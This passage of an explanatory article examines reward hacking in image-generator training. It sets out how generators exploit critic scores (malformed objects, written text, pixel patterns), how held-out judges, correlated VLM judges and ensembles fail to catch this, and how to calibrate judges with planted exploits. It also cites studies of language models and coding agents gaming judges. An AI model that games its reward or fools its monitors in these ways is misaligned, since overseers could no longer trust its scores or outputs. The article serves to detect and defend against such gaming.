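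Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually get between 43% and 57% right, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score did worse than chance, so they tended to score the flawed picture higher. The detector and ORM gave both pictures the same score in over 70% of pairs. When the scores differed, they were right about three times out of four.

For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", HPS gave the clean picture 0.329 and the flawed one 0.336. The detector gave both pictures 0.4 and ORM gave both its top score, so checking an HPS-trained generator with either of them would not have revealed the flaw in that picture.

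The result for Aesthetic Score weakens some earlier evidence. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) trained generators on ImageReward and took an accompanying rise in Aesthetic Score as a sign of very little over-optimization. But a score that tends to favour malformed objects could rise while objects get worse. The rise isn't always misleading, though. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a generator trained on ImageReward got a higher Aesthetic Score than every method it was compared with, and people preferred its pictures too.

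ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own judge. They took an ordinary VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and asked it whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. A program then reworded the question again and again, using about 200 labelled pictures to find wording that separated clean from flawed ones. The score is the probability of a "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes))

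The paper doesn't report whether those 200 pictures overlap with the 202 test pairs, so the 80% may be too high. Still, asking a general model a narrow question did better than every commonly used critic in the table. ArtifactReward also didn't rise meaningfully during training on any of the four critics.

### A rise in realism that could be genuine

One result seems to conflict with this account. WISE is a set of prompts that require general knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", and GPT-4o grades the resulting pictures. It rated pictures from the HPS-trained Janus-Pro as more realistic than those from Janus-Pro without HPS training, at 0.45 against 0.36. Either HPS training actually made the pictures more realistic, or GPT-4o was fooled as well.

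Those figures are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter version, which helps separate the two explanations.

| Measure | 1B, untrained | 1B, after HPS | 7B, untrained | 7B, after HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (GPT-4o) | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| Fit to the prompt (GPT-4o) | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.416 |
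| Aesthetic quality (GPT-4o) | 0.379 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.653 |
| Faithfulness (EvalAlign) | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.869 | 0.854 |

GPT-4o's realism grade rose for the small model but fell for the larger one, which suggests that GPT-4o does not simply reward the HPS look. The two models ended up close together, at 0.45 and 0.47. HPS training may push any generator towards a similar style, which improves poor pictures and worsens better ones. If so, the small model's gain was probably real, though it started low.

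The other measures suggest that the gain didn't extend to the structure of objects. EvalAlign, which uses a fine-tuned VLM to check how faithful a picture is to reality, gave both models slightly lower scores after HPS training. When the team added ArtifactReward to HPS as a second critic, GPT-4o's realism grade for the larger model jumped to 0.66, so GPT-4o seems to respond to broken objects. The study has no human ratings of the trained generators, so this explanation rests entirely on automatic judges.

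GPT-4o's aesthetic grade for the chairs rose for both sizes, even where realism fell. A company that checked only the aesthetic grade would have approved both generators.

### Judges that started as the same network

Many scores with different names come from a few pretrained networks. Eyring and colleagues list the encoders behind their four critics, and *HPSv3++* (2026) describes the later shift from CLIP and BLIP to VLMs. The table also includes the preference model from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained it on votes from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them.

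| Score | Network it started from |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore, in the version Eyring and colleagues used | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP |
| ImageReward | BLIP |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL |
| ArtifactReward | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Arena preference model | Qwen3.6 |

Teams don't always account for these relationships when they pick a judge. *VARD* (2025) trained generators on Aesthetic Score, ImageReward or PickScore and used HPSv2 as the outside judge, on the grounds that all of them reflect human preferences. In the PickScore runs, the critic and the judge had the same type of encoder. The newest judges mostly no longer use CLIP, but three of those in the table come from the Qwen family, so a team could make the same mistake with VLMs. A VLM backbone doesn't prevent gaming either. The high-scoring but unfaithful HPSv3 picture in *AutoRubric-T2I*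 came after only 500 steps of training.

It's less clear how much a shared origin matters in practice. Eyring and colleagues ran their noise optimization with three of the four critics and used the fourth as the judge. The table shows how often the left-out judge's score rose for each of three generators.

| Left-out judge | PixArt-α DMD | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 95.1% | 80.4% | 74.2% |
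| PickScore | 97.6% | 91.1% | 82.3% |
| HPSv2 | 97.7% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| ImageReward | 88.7% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Eyring and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 and PickScore agree more closely with the other scores because they have similar encoders. But their CLIPScore uses the same type of encoder, and its figures are the lowest in the table for two of the three generators. Unlike CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore were also trained on human choices between pictures. Two judges trained for the same purpose may therefore agree more than two that only started from the same network.

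Most of these gains were probably real. In a study, paid online participants chose images made using all four critics over plain SD-Turbo's in 77% of comparisons. The method also raised SD-Turbo's average score on GenEval, which checks images with an object detector, from 0.49 to 0.62. And because it keeps the generator's weights fixed and runs for only 50 steps, it is less able to exploit the critics' flaws than 3,000 steps of training.

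One of the results may still be inflated because the critic and the model that graded the images are related. When Eyring and colleagues optimized SD-Turbo on one critic at a time, ImageReward raised the score for putting the right colours on the right objects from 0.55 to 0.77, while the three CLIP-based critics raised it only to 0.63–0.66. A BLIP model grades that test by answering questions about the picture, and ImageReward also started from a BLIP model. ImageReward may be a better critic for colours, but the test can't rule out that it did better because it is related to the grader.

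### Searching with a critic

The same comparison includes ImageSelect, which keeps the highest-scoring of several images, an approach also called verifier search. For SD-Turbo, ImageSelect raised the BLIP-graded colour score from 0.55 to 0.72, and gradient optimization raised it to 0.78. Both methods raised the spatial relations score, which an object detector grades, from 0.17 to 0.22.

The extra gain from gradients was almost entirely limited to the test whose grader is related to a critic. That fits the expectation that gradients find more critic-specific exploits than selection does, but the two tests also measure different skills, and colours may be easier to fix than positions once the noise can change.

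### Four critics scored by one another

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, by Ba, Zhang and colleagues, provides a full cross-table. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with DRaFT, which uses the critic's gradients to update the generator's weights. Here the gradients pass through only the generator's last two steps. Hong and colleagues note that DRaFT's developers had already seen trained generators lose variety and pick up visual patterns specific to each critic.

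One run used CLIP as the only critic, and the team recorded four scores every 100 steps. Two of the scores came from ICT and HP, preference-trained judges from the team's earlier work. ICT mostly reflects how well a picture fits its prompt, and HP mostly reflects how much people would like it.

| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (critic) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
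| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

ICT rose with the critic, while HPS and HP fell, even though HPS started from a CLIP model. A company using ICT as its judge would have kept training, even though the fall in HP was a reason to stop. By step 200, the critic had already made nearly half of its gain, with almost no sign of decline in the other scores. The tradeoff was worst late in training, between steps 300 and 400, when CLIP gained less than one percentage point and HP lost more than three.

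The team also trained a separate generator on each of the four critics and took its best checkpoint. They then counted how often each judge scored the trained generator's picture above the untrained generator's picture for the same prompt.

| Trained on | Judge: ICT | Judge: HP | Judge: CLIP | Judge: HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 57.0% | 36.8% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| HP | 52.5% | 90.3% | 44.3% | 57.3% |
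| CLIP | 49.0% | 47.1% | 52.6% | 46.8% |
| HPS | 50.1% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 88.3% |

In nine of the twelve cases where critic and judge differ, fewer than half of the pictures improved. Training on HPS raised HPS for 88.3% of pictures, but all four scores rose for only 8.0%. In the same run, average PickScore, which isn't in the table, fell from 22.74 to 22.69, even though PickScore has the same kind of encoder as HPSv2. PickScore also stayed flat in Hong and colleagues' HPS run. These results suggest that training a generator on one CLIP-based preference model often doesn't raise its scores from another.

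The average score can rise even when most pictures score lower. After HPS training, the average CLIP score was 0.350, up from 0.337 for the untrained generator, although CLIP scored only 37.1% of the pictures higher. A minority of pictures must therefore have gained a lot while most lost a little. A company that approves chairs one at a time should look at the share that improved rather than the average.

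### What people preferred

Ten annotators compared pictures from Ba and colleagues' own method with pictures from its rivals. They chose the new method's picture over the untrained generator's in 76.3% of cases, over the HPS-trained generator's in 74.2% and over the HP-trained generator's in 61.3%. They didn't compare the rivals with one another, but the formula behind PickScore gives an estimate if it also describes these annotators. Writing M for the new method, A for a trained rival and U for the untrained generator,

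odds(A beats U) = odds(M beats U) / odds(M beats A)

For the HPS-trained generator, the estimated odds that people would choose its picture over the untrained generator's are 3.23 / 2.87 = 1.12, or a probability of about 53%. HPS gave the trained picture the higher score 88% of the time. For the HP-trained generator, people would choose the trained picture an estimated 67% of the time, while HP scored it higher 90% of the time. Both critics overstated the improvement, HPS by about 35 percentage points and HP by about 23.

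The held-out judges ranked the two generators in the same order as people did. Averaged over the other three scores, the HP-trained generator's pictures won 51% of comparisons and the HPS-trained generator's won 43%. This is weak evidence because there were only two generators, and people and judges evaluated pictures from different prompts. The published human percentages are also all multiples of 1/93, so each may rest on only 93 comparisons, too few to distinguish 53% from an even split.

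Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, show how little we may learn about a generator from the score of the critic it was trained on. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore in two ways. Flow-GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised the average score from 21.70 to 22.82, and their own method, Adv-GRPO, raised it to 22.78. Adv-GRPO compares the generator's scores with those of reference pictures made by another generator. Whenever the generator's own pictures score higher, it retrains part of PickScore to tell the two sets apart.

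PickScore's formula predicts that, with a difference of 0.04, people will choose Flow-GRPO's picture about 51% of the time. But twelve evaluators compared pictures for 100 prompts and rated Adv-GRPO's higher for image quality in 70% of cases. With a critic that checks whether a picture contains the requested lettering, both methods reached 91% accuracy, but evaluators found Adv-GRPO's pictures more attractive 85.3% of the time.

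Both methods there used PickScore as their critic, so that comparison had no held-out judge. In another run, Mao and colleagues trained a generator on DINOv2, the encoder that learned without captions, after adding a small network that distinguishes reference pictures from generated ones. This generator averaged only 21.90 on PickScore, which it had never trained on, while Flow-GRPO averaged 22.82. That gap implies that people should prefer Flow-GRPO's picture about 72% of the time, but the evaluators chose the DINOv2-trained generator's picture for quality in 93.5% of cases. PickScore couldn't compare the two fairly because only Flow-GRPO had trained on it. The furniture company would have the same problem if it ranked several design tools by a score that one of them had trained on.

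### Recent generators, two VLM judges and public votes

Ban and colleagues ran the newest and largest comparison, training two strong generators from 2025 and 2026, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4. When they trained FLUX.2 on either PickScore or the Arena preference model alone, the critic's score kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then declined. Two VLMs compared the best checkpoint of each run with the generator before this training. A figure below 50% means that the VLM judged that training had made the pictures worse.

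| Generator | Critic | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Arena model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2 | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| FLUX.2 | PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, plus object and lettering checks in some stages | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena model and a lettering check | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore and a lettering check | 33.4% | 40.3% |

Both VLMs rejected the generator trained mainly on three CLIP-based scores, as well as both versions of Ideogram 4. They disagree on the first two rows, but all four of those figures are fairly close to 50%. Only GPT-5.4 is strictly a held-out judge here, because the team used Gemini to pick the best checkpoint of each run.

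Ban and colleagues got better results by adding checklist questions about each prompt to the preference critic. Among 205 failures of the best FLUX.2 model trained this way, they found two recurring faults. Some pictures contained unrequested garbled text, similar to the numbers that the other generator learned to write for LLaVA. Others looked like photographs although the prompt had named an illustration style.

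The team entered three of its improved generators on the Arena leaderboard, where the public's blind votes give each model a rating. A rating difference d corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column of the next table gives this formula's result for each generator's gain over its untrained version. The ranges for the VLM judges cover generators trained with either of the two preference critics.

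| Generator | Rating gain | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 with checklists | 57.5 | 58–64% | 56–61% | 58% |
| FLUX.2, two trained versions merged | 69.3 | 63–66% | 57–62% | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 with checklists | 19.5 | 54–55% | 53–62% | 53% |

Both VLMs and the public rated these generators higher after training, and the VLMs' estimates were mostly within a few points of the voters' ratings. Gemini's estimate for FLUX.2 was somewhat too high, as might be expected since Gemini was used to choose the checkpoints. The voters' ratings have margins of error of up to 14 points either way, so they are approximate too.

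However, all three generators were successful. A public vote on one that the VLMs rejected would have been a harder test, but none was held. Ban and colleagues also trained Ideogram 4 with an earlier recipe that combined the Arena model with a simpler checklist. Gemini chose the trained generator's pictures over the untrained generator's 40% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 58% of the time. If a company had used only one of these judges, its decision to scrap or release the generator would have depended on which judge it used.

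## When a held-out judge reveals gaming

If the furniture company trains its generator on a critic C and checks the drawings with a held-out judge J, the check depends on four premises:

- The exploit is peculiar to C.
- J responds to true quality.
- No information about J reaches the generator.
- The gap between the two scores exceeds their ordinary disagreement.

When all four conditions hold, a rise in C without a matching rise in J is good evidence of gaming. The company can miss the gaming if the exploit also fools J or if information about J has leaked into training. It can raise a false alarm if J doesn't respond to quality or if the gap is ordinary.

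### Exploits peculiar to the critic

In experiments so far, pixel patterns optimized on one CLIP model mostly don't fool others, but written words and malformed objects can fool several judges at once. Research on reward models, which score text much as preference models score pictures, helps explain what makes a judge share the critic's errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times for each task, again changing only the seed. They then used one reward model to pick the best of many responses and the others to score that response. The table shows, for the largest models, how far each score rose above the average for a single response.

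| Task | Critic that chose | Judge with the same pretraining | Judge with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Assistant's answers, best of 32 | 1.71 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

For summaries, judges with the same pretraining as the critic confirmed 89% of its gain, and judges with different pretraining confirmed 76%. Both groups scored the same summaries and were about equally accurate on ordinary text, so the 13-point difference probably came from errors that the first group shared with the critic. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, so they may be closer to the first group.

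Shared preference data can also hide gaming. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, then judged them with both a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same preferences as the critics and PaLM-2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. PaLM-2's verdicts revealed more reward hacking. A company that trains a judge on the critic's data may therefore get results that are too favourable, even if the judge is a different network.

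### Judges that respond to quality

A flat J is evidence of gaming only if J normally rises when the chairs get better. If J gave random scores, it would stay flat while C rose during training, and the company would conclude that the generator was gaming C whether or not it was.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by treating one model's score as the truth. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, optimized a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. When they kept the best of n answers, the change in the gold score followed

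R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the original language model, and α and β are fitted numbers. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d), and the score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The gold score fell less steeply with larger proxies. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, and worked much like stopping training early.

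The company hopes to see the same rise and fall in J. But the gold score was the true quality by definition, and no image judge's score is. Gao and colleagues warn that real reward models may be substantially correlated, in which case J could keep rising after quality has begun to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters, whose score it also treats as the truth.

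Wang and colleagues' survey describes an evaluator as compressing many qualities into one score, so very different outputs, such as three-legged and four-legged armchairs, can get the same score. Held-out tests for AI-written code have a similar problem. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by programming agents, finds such tests useful but not foolproof, partly because they don't cover everything a program should do.

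Some faults aren't visible in any single picture. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, study generators whose pictures become too alike during reward training. One of their measures of variety is

variety = 1 − ‖average of z‖²

where z is a picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, from a network trained to match human judgments of similarity. If every armchair is identical, the average also has length 1 and the variety is 0. A judge that scores one drawing at a time can't detect this, because each drawing may be good. When Passaro and colleagues rewarded the generator for staying varied or close to its original range of pictures, it produced up to 29% more variety than a KL penalty did at the same reward.

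### Leaks through selection

The company can leak information about J without using J's score as a training reward. Suppose it saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of the generator from different points in training. Nine draw chairs with an exploit that J catches, and the tenth uses an exploit that J misses. If the company releases the checkpoint that J scores highest, it will probably release the tenth, and J will have acted as a second critic.

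Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also inflates that score by chance. If the ten checkpoints are equally good and J's average for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest average will be about 1.5 points too high. The company can reduce this error by using more test pictures, but that won't help with an exploit that consistently fools J.

Using J's score to choose prompts, training settings or the strength of the KL penalty has the same effect, as does stopping training when J's score peaks. One choice among ten options passes on far less information about J than thousands of rewards do, but a team that tunes its system for months makes many such choices. J can also influence the generator if it was used to filter or label the generator's training pictures.

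Information can also leak from the test set to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of a 15-directory sample of software projects. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same instructions gave 51.9% agreement. The judge also favoured certain keywords, and an automatic optimizer in the same project began adding a standard preamble full of them to every explanation.

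The company can keep one judge for choosing checkpoints and a separate one for the final check. But each time the company retrains the generator after the final judge rejects it, that judge becomes less independent. Retraining the critic or judge on each newly found exploit isn't a complete solution either. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and the models they score can adapt to each other and end up with shared blind spots.

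### Gaps that arise without gaming

C usually rises more than J even when nothing has gone wrong. Gao and colleagues explain this with a proxy score that equals true quality X plus independent noise Z. When both follow normal distributions and the noise averages zero, selecting answers with a high proxy score raises expected quality by only this share of the proxy's gain:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

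If quality and noise vary equally, only half of the gain is real, and the rest comes from noise. In this model, quality never falls as the proxy rises, so such noise can explain a gap between C and J but not a lasting decline in quality.

The same reasoning gives the company a baseline. If C's and J's scores on ordinary drawings are jointly normal with correlation r, selecting drawings by C should produce a gain ratio (J's rise relative to C's) of about r. With r = 0.5, if C's score rises by two standard deviations, J's should rise by about one. The company can measure r before training and look for a gain ratio well below it. This baseline is less reliable after long training, when the drawings no longer resemble those used to measure r.

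J can also fall without gaming, most simply by chance. In the earlier example of four faulty chairs, J's average fell by 3 points, but the individual changes were +4, −2, −8 and −6. The standard error of that average is about 2.6 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 100 chairs that varied as much, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and a 3-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance.

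A real improvement can also lower a score that J gives. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong and colleagues added their artifact detector to HPS as a second critic for the smaller Janus-Pro generator. GPT-4o's realism grade rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic grade fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A company that used only the aesthetic grade might have rejected a generator that drew more realistic objects.

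A new style may also be rare in J's training data, or J's provider may have updated the model between the two measurements. The company can check for an update by scoring the old drawings again alongside the new ones. People can then look at the drawings whose scores fell most and decide whether the chairs are worse.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

Suppose the generator games C in 20% of its drawings, and J passes 95% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 drawings, 200 are gamed and 800 are honest. If 10% of the exploits transfer, J passes 20 gamed drawings and 760 honest ones, so 2.6% of the passed drawings are gamed (20/780). If 70% transfer, J passes 140 gamed drawings, and the share rises to 15.6% (140/900).

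| Exploits that transfer | Chance that a passed drawing is gamed | Chance that a failed drawing is gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 70% | 15.6% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

At a transfer rate of 70%, a failure raises the probability of gaming from 20% to 60%, while a pass lowers it only to 15.6%. The company can act on a failure without a very precise estimate of the transfer rate, but it can't interpret a pass until it has measured that rate. At 95%, J passes gamed and honest drawings equally often, so its verdict is useless. Above 95%, a pass raises the probability of gaming. This can happen. In Hong and colleagues' test, Aesthetic Score tended to rate the flawed pictures higher.

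The share of gamed drawings matters too, and it tends to grow during training. If it reaches 60% and the transfer rate is still 70%, 52.5% of the passed drawings are gamed.

These calculations also assume a varied mix of exploits, but a generator may repeat a single exploit in every drawing. The transfer rate for that exploit could be close to 0% or 100%. In that case, a thousand passed drawings with the same missing leg are hardly better evidence than one.

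### Adding a second judge

Suppose the company adds a second judge, and gamed drawings fool each judge 30% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, a gamed drawing fools both 9% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

P(both fooled) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the rate for one judge. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, this gives 0.09 + 0.126 = 21.6%. Once a drawing has fooled one judge, it fools the other 72% of the time.

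With 20% of drawings gamed, a pass from one such judge leaves a 7.3% chance of gaming. Requiring a pass from both lowers it to 2.4% if their errors are independent, but only to about 5.6% if the correlation on gamed drawings is 0.6. (Both figures assume that each judge independently passes 95% of honest drawings.)

Correlations of this size do occur among strong language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two written responses. The three judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Across six frontier models, judges from different companies shared errors about as much (0.42) as different versions of Gemini did (0.40).

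A standard formula converts the average correlation among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the total above 1/0.6, or 1.67. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this calculation to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

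Panels can still help even when their judges make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for products in online shops. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

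Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations between frontier models and small open-weight ones, averaging 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three frontier judges from different companies (93.3%). The furniture company might therefore use a weaker but unusual judge to flag drawings for human inspection, without giving it an equal vote.

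All these correlations come from text and from mistakes that nobody had optimized for. They may be higher or lower for image exploits, so the company should measure the correlations between its own judges. Counting the judges isn't enough, because judges with different names can be built on similar models. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators on checks of composition or lettering, follows the common practice of reporting scores not used in training. It reports five, and three of them started from CLIP models: Aesthetic Score, PickScore and CLIPScore. The other two are ImageReward and HPSv3.

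### Ensembles as critics

Besides adding a judge, developers can use several models as the critic. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used each critic to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model rated the pick above an ordinary summary 90% of the time for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for single models.

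The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with small critics. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for an assistant's answers as the KL penalty gets weaker.

| Critic | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, averaged | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds, averaged | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

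Using different pretraining seeds delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. The share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. They attribute this to all the members making the same errors on text far from their training data, which leaves little disagreement there to warn the company.

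Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less computing power or work better. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that attach several scoring heads to one shared network, fine-tune a small set of extra weights for each member, or average the weights of several reward models. Sharing a pretrained network saves computing power, but it also gives every member the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful to vary. A stronger judge can also help. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, within a model family, weaker judges tend to be hacked faster when they supply the training reward.

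### Matching the safeguard to the exploit

No safeguard covers every exploit. The table combines results from the earlier image experiments with what each method can and can't detect in principle, so it isn't a ranking from a single test.

| Safeguard | Exploits it is suited to catch | Exploits it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with another encoder and training objective | Patterns tied to the critic's weights | Written words, shared blind spots |
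| Adversarially trained judge | Changes like those in its training | Visible patches, new kinds of exploit |
| Detector trained on known artifacts | Malformed objects like its examples | Unfamiliar faults, poor fit to the prompt |
| New views or crops | Flat shapes, patterns that need an exact position | Faults that every view shows and the judge ignores |
| Masking of text | Prompts and labels written in the picture | Any exploit without lettering |
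| Physical or geometric tests | Uneven legs, sloping seats, weak joints | Ugly or unsuitable designs |
| Human samples | Most faults that people can see | Rare faults, hidden weaknesses |

A judge with a different encoder is a sensible default when the company doesn't yet know what the generator will exploit. Adversarial training protects against a narrower range of exploits. In the earlier tests, visible patches still fooled adversarially trained encoders, and newly optimized images still scored well on a retrained CLIP model.

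Artifact detectors are useful even alongside an ensemble. T2I-R1, a recipe for training image generators, already combines four critics, including HPS and an object detector. Adding Hong and colleagues' artifact detector raised the images' realism score, as graded by GPT-4o, from 0.49 to 0.56. But because that detector was part of the training reward, the company would need a different detector to check the result. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* similarly added a reward against hacks after finding garbled text and style drift. Its related penalty for unwanted additions removed some clutter but could over-correct when applied to every prompt.

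New views give a judge information that the original picture lacks, as the untextured views did in the DreamFusion re-test. These views have to stay out of training, and a tool that draws only flat pictures can't provide a true view of a chair's back. Cropping the picture and blurring any text in it take less effort and work on any drawing. If a crop raises or lowers the score sharply, someone should look at the drawing, because the crop may have removed an exploit or a real part of the chair, such as the seat.

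For a product, physical tests come closest to measuring the quality that matters. With a three-dimensional model of the armchair, software can check whether all four feet touch the floor and simulate a person's weight on the seat. The look of the wood grain doesn't affect either result. If the company used the simulator as a critic, a generator could still exploit its errors. The tests also need more information than a single drawing contains.

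Human checks should focus on drawings that J passed, because those contain the gaming J missed. If people inspect 300 randomly chosen passes and find no bad chairs, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passes are bad. Inspecting some drawings that J failed will show how many are false alarms. People can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the chair's weak joint isn't visible, showing the same drawing to more people won't reveal it.

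### Calibrating a judge on planted exploits

Before relying on J, the company can measure its transfer rate by planting known exploits in drawings. It can take drawings of armchairs that don't game C and make copies with a missing leg, the prompt carved into the backrest, or a pixel pattern optimized on C. A copy is a valid test of gaming only if it keeps or raises C's score and people confirm that the chair is worse or no better.

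The company first uses honest drawings to set a pass mark. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this for language models that grade suspected hacking from 0 to 10. Because judges use different parts of the scale, it sets a separate threshold for each judge and task, chosen so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. The judge's instructions describe how the task is evaluated but don't reveal the particular hack. The furniture company should also withhold the hack, since a judge told to look for missing legs may do well on planted missing legs and badly on anything else.

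It should then measure the pass rate on fresh drawings, separately for each exploit. The published results for those language judges come from the same data that the researchers used to choose prompts and thresholds, so they may be too favourable. Suppose J passes 4% of the drawings with pixel patterns, 62% of those with carved prompts and 85% of those with missing legs. The average is about 50%, but if a generator learns to leave out legs, J would pass 85% of its gamed drawings. If 20% of its drawings were gamed this way, about 18% of those that passed would be gamed.

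A small sample leaves J's pass rate for exploits uncertain. If J passes 10 of 100 planted exploits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. Assuming again that 20% of all drawings are gamed, the chance that a drawing J passes is gamed would then be between about 1.4% and 4.4%.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies a similar audit to language models that solve problems for a judge's approval. Before training, the researchers measured each judge's exposure to 14 exploit patterns and recorded which one they expected the model to exploit first. During training, they measured how often wrong answers used a pattern and still won approval, and subtracted the initial rate so that the judge's existing errors didn't count as hacking. The company could likewise subtract J's pass rate for equally bad chairs without the planted exploit.

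A weakness in the judge matters only if the generator produces outputs that exploit it. In one control run, a model not primed with the patterns used them in only 5 of 76,800 answers and never developed an exploit. Missing legs are probably a bigger danger to the furniture company than an elaborate pixel pattern, because its generator already draws some three-legged chairs by accident.

Planted tests should include subtle cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had a Claude judge and a GPT judge decide whether AI agents had exploited them. For one Claude agent, the judges agreed on 98.3% of runs with two kinds of data leak. On a third task, where the data contained no useful signal, they agreed on 85.0% of runs, with the Claude judge reporting hacking in 25.0% and the GPT judge in 36.7%. Testing only the obvious leaks would have made the two judges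 look interchangeable.

The set also needs harmless changes, such as a new background or upholstery colour, and real improvements, such as a levelled seat. J should hardly change with the harmless changes and rise with the improvements. These drawings test whether J responds to quality. Planted exploits alone can't test this, because a judge that rejected everything would catch them all.

Finally, the company can train a spare generator on C with no KL penalty until people see the chairs getting worse, then check whether J's score falls. This produces exploits that nobody thought to plant. J may still miss other exploits in the real run, so the company should keep sampling drawings that pass and add any new exploit to the planted set.
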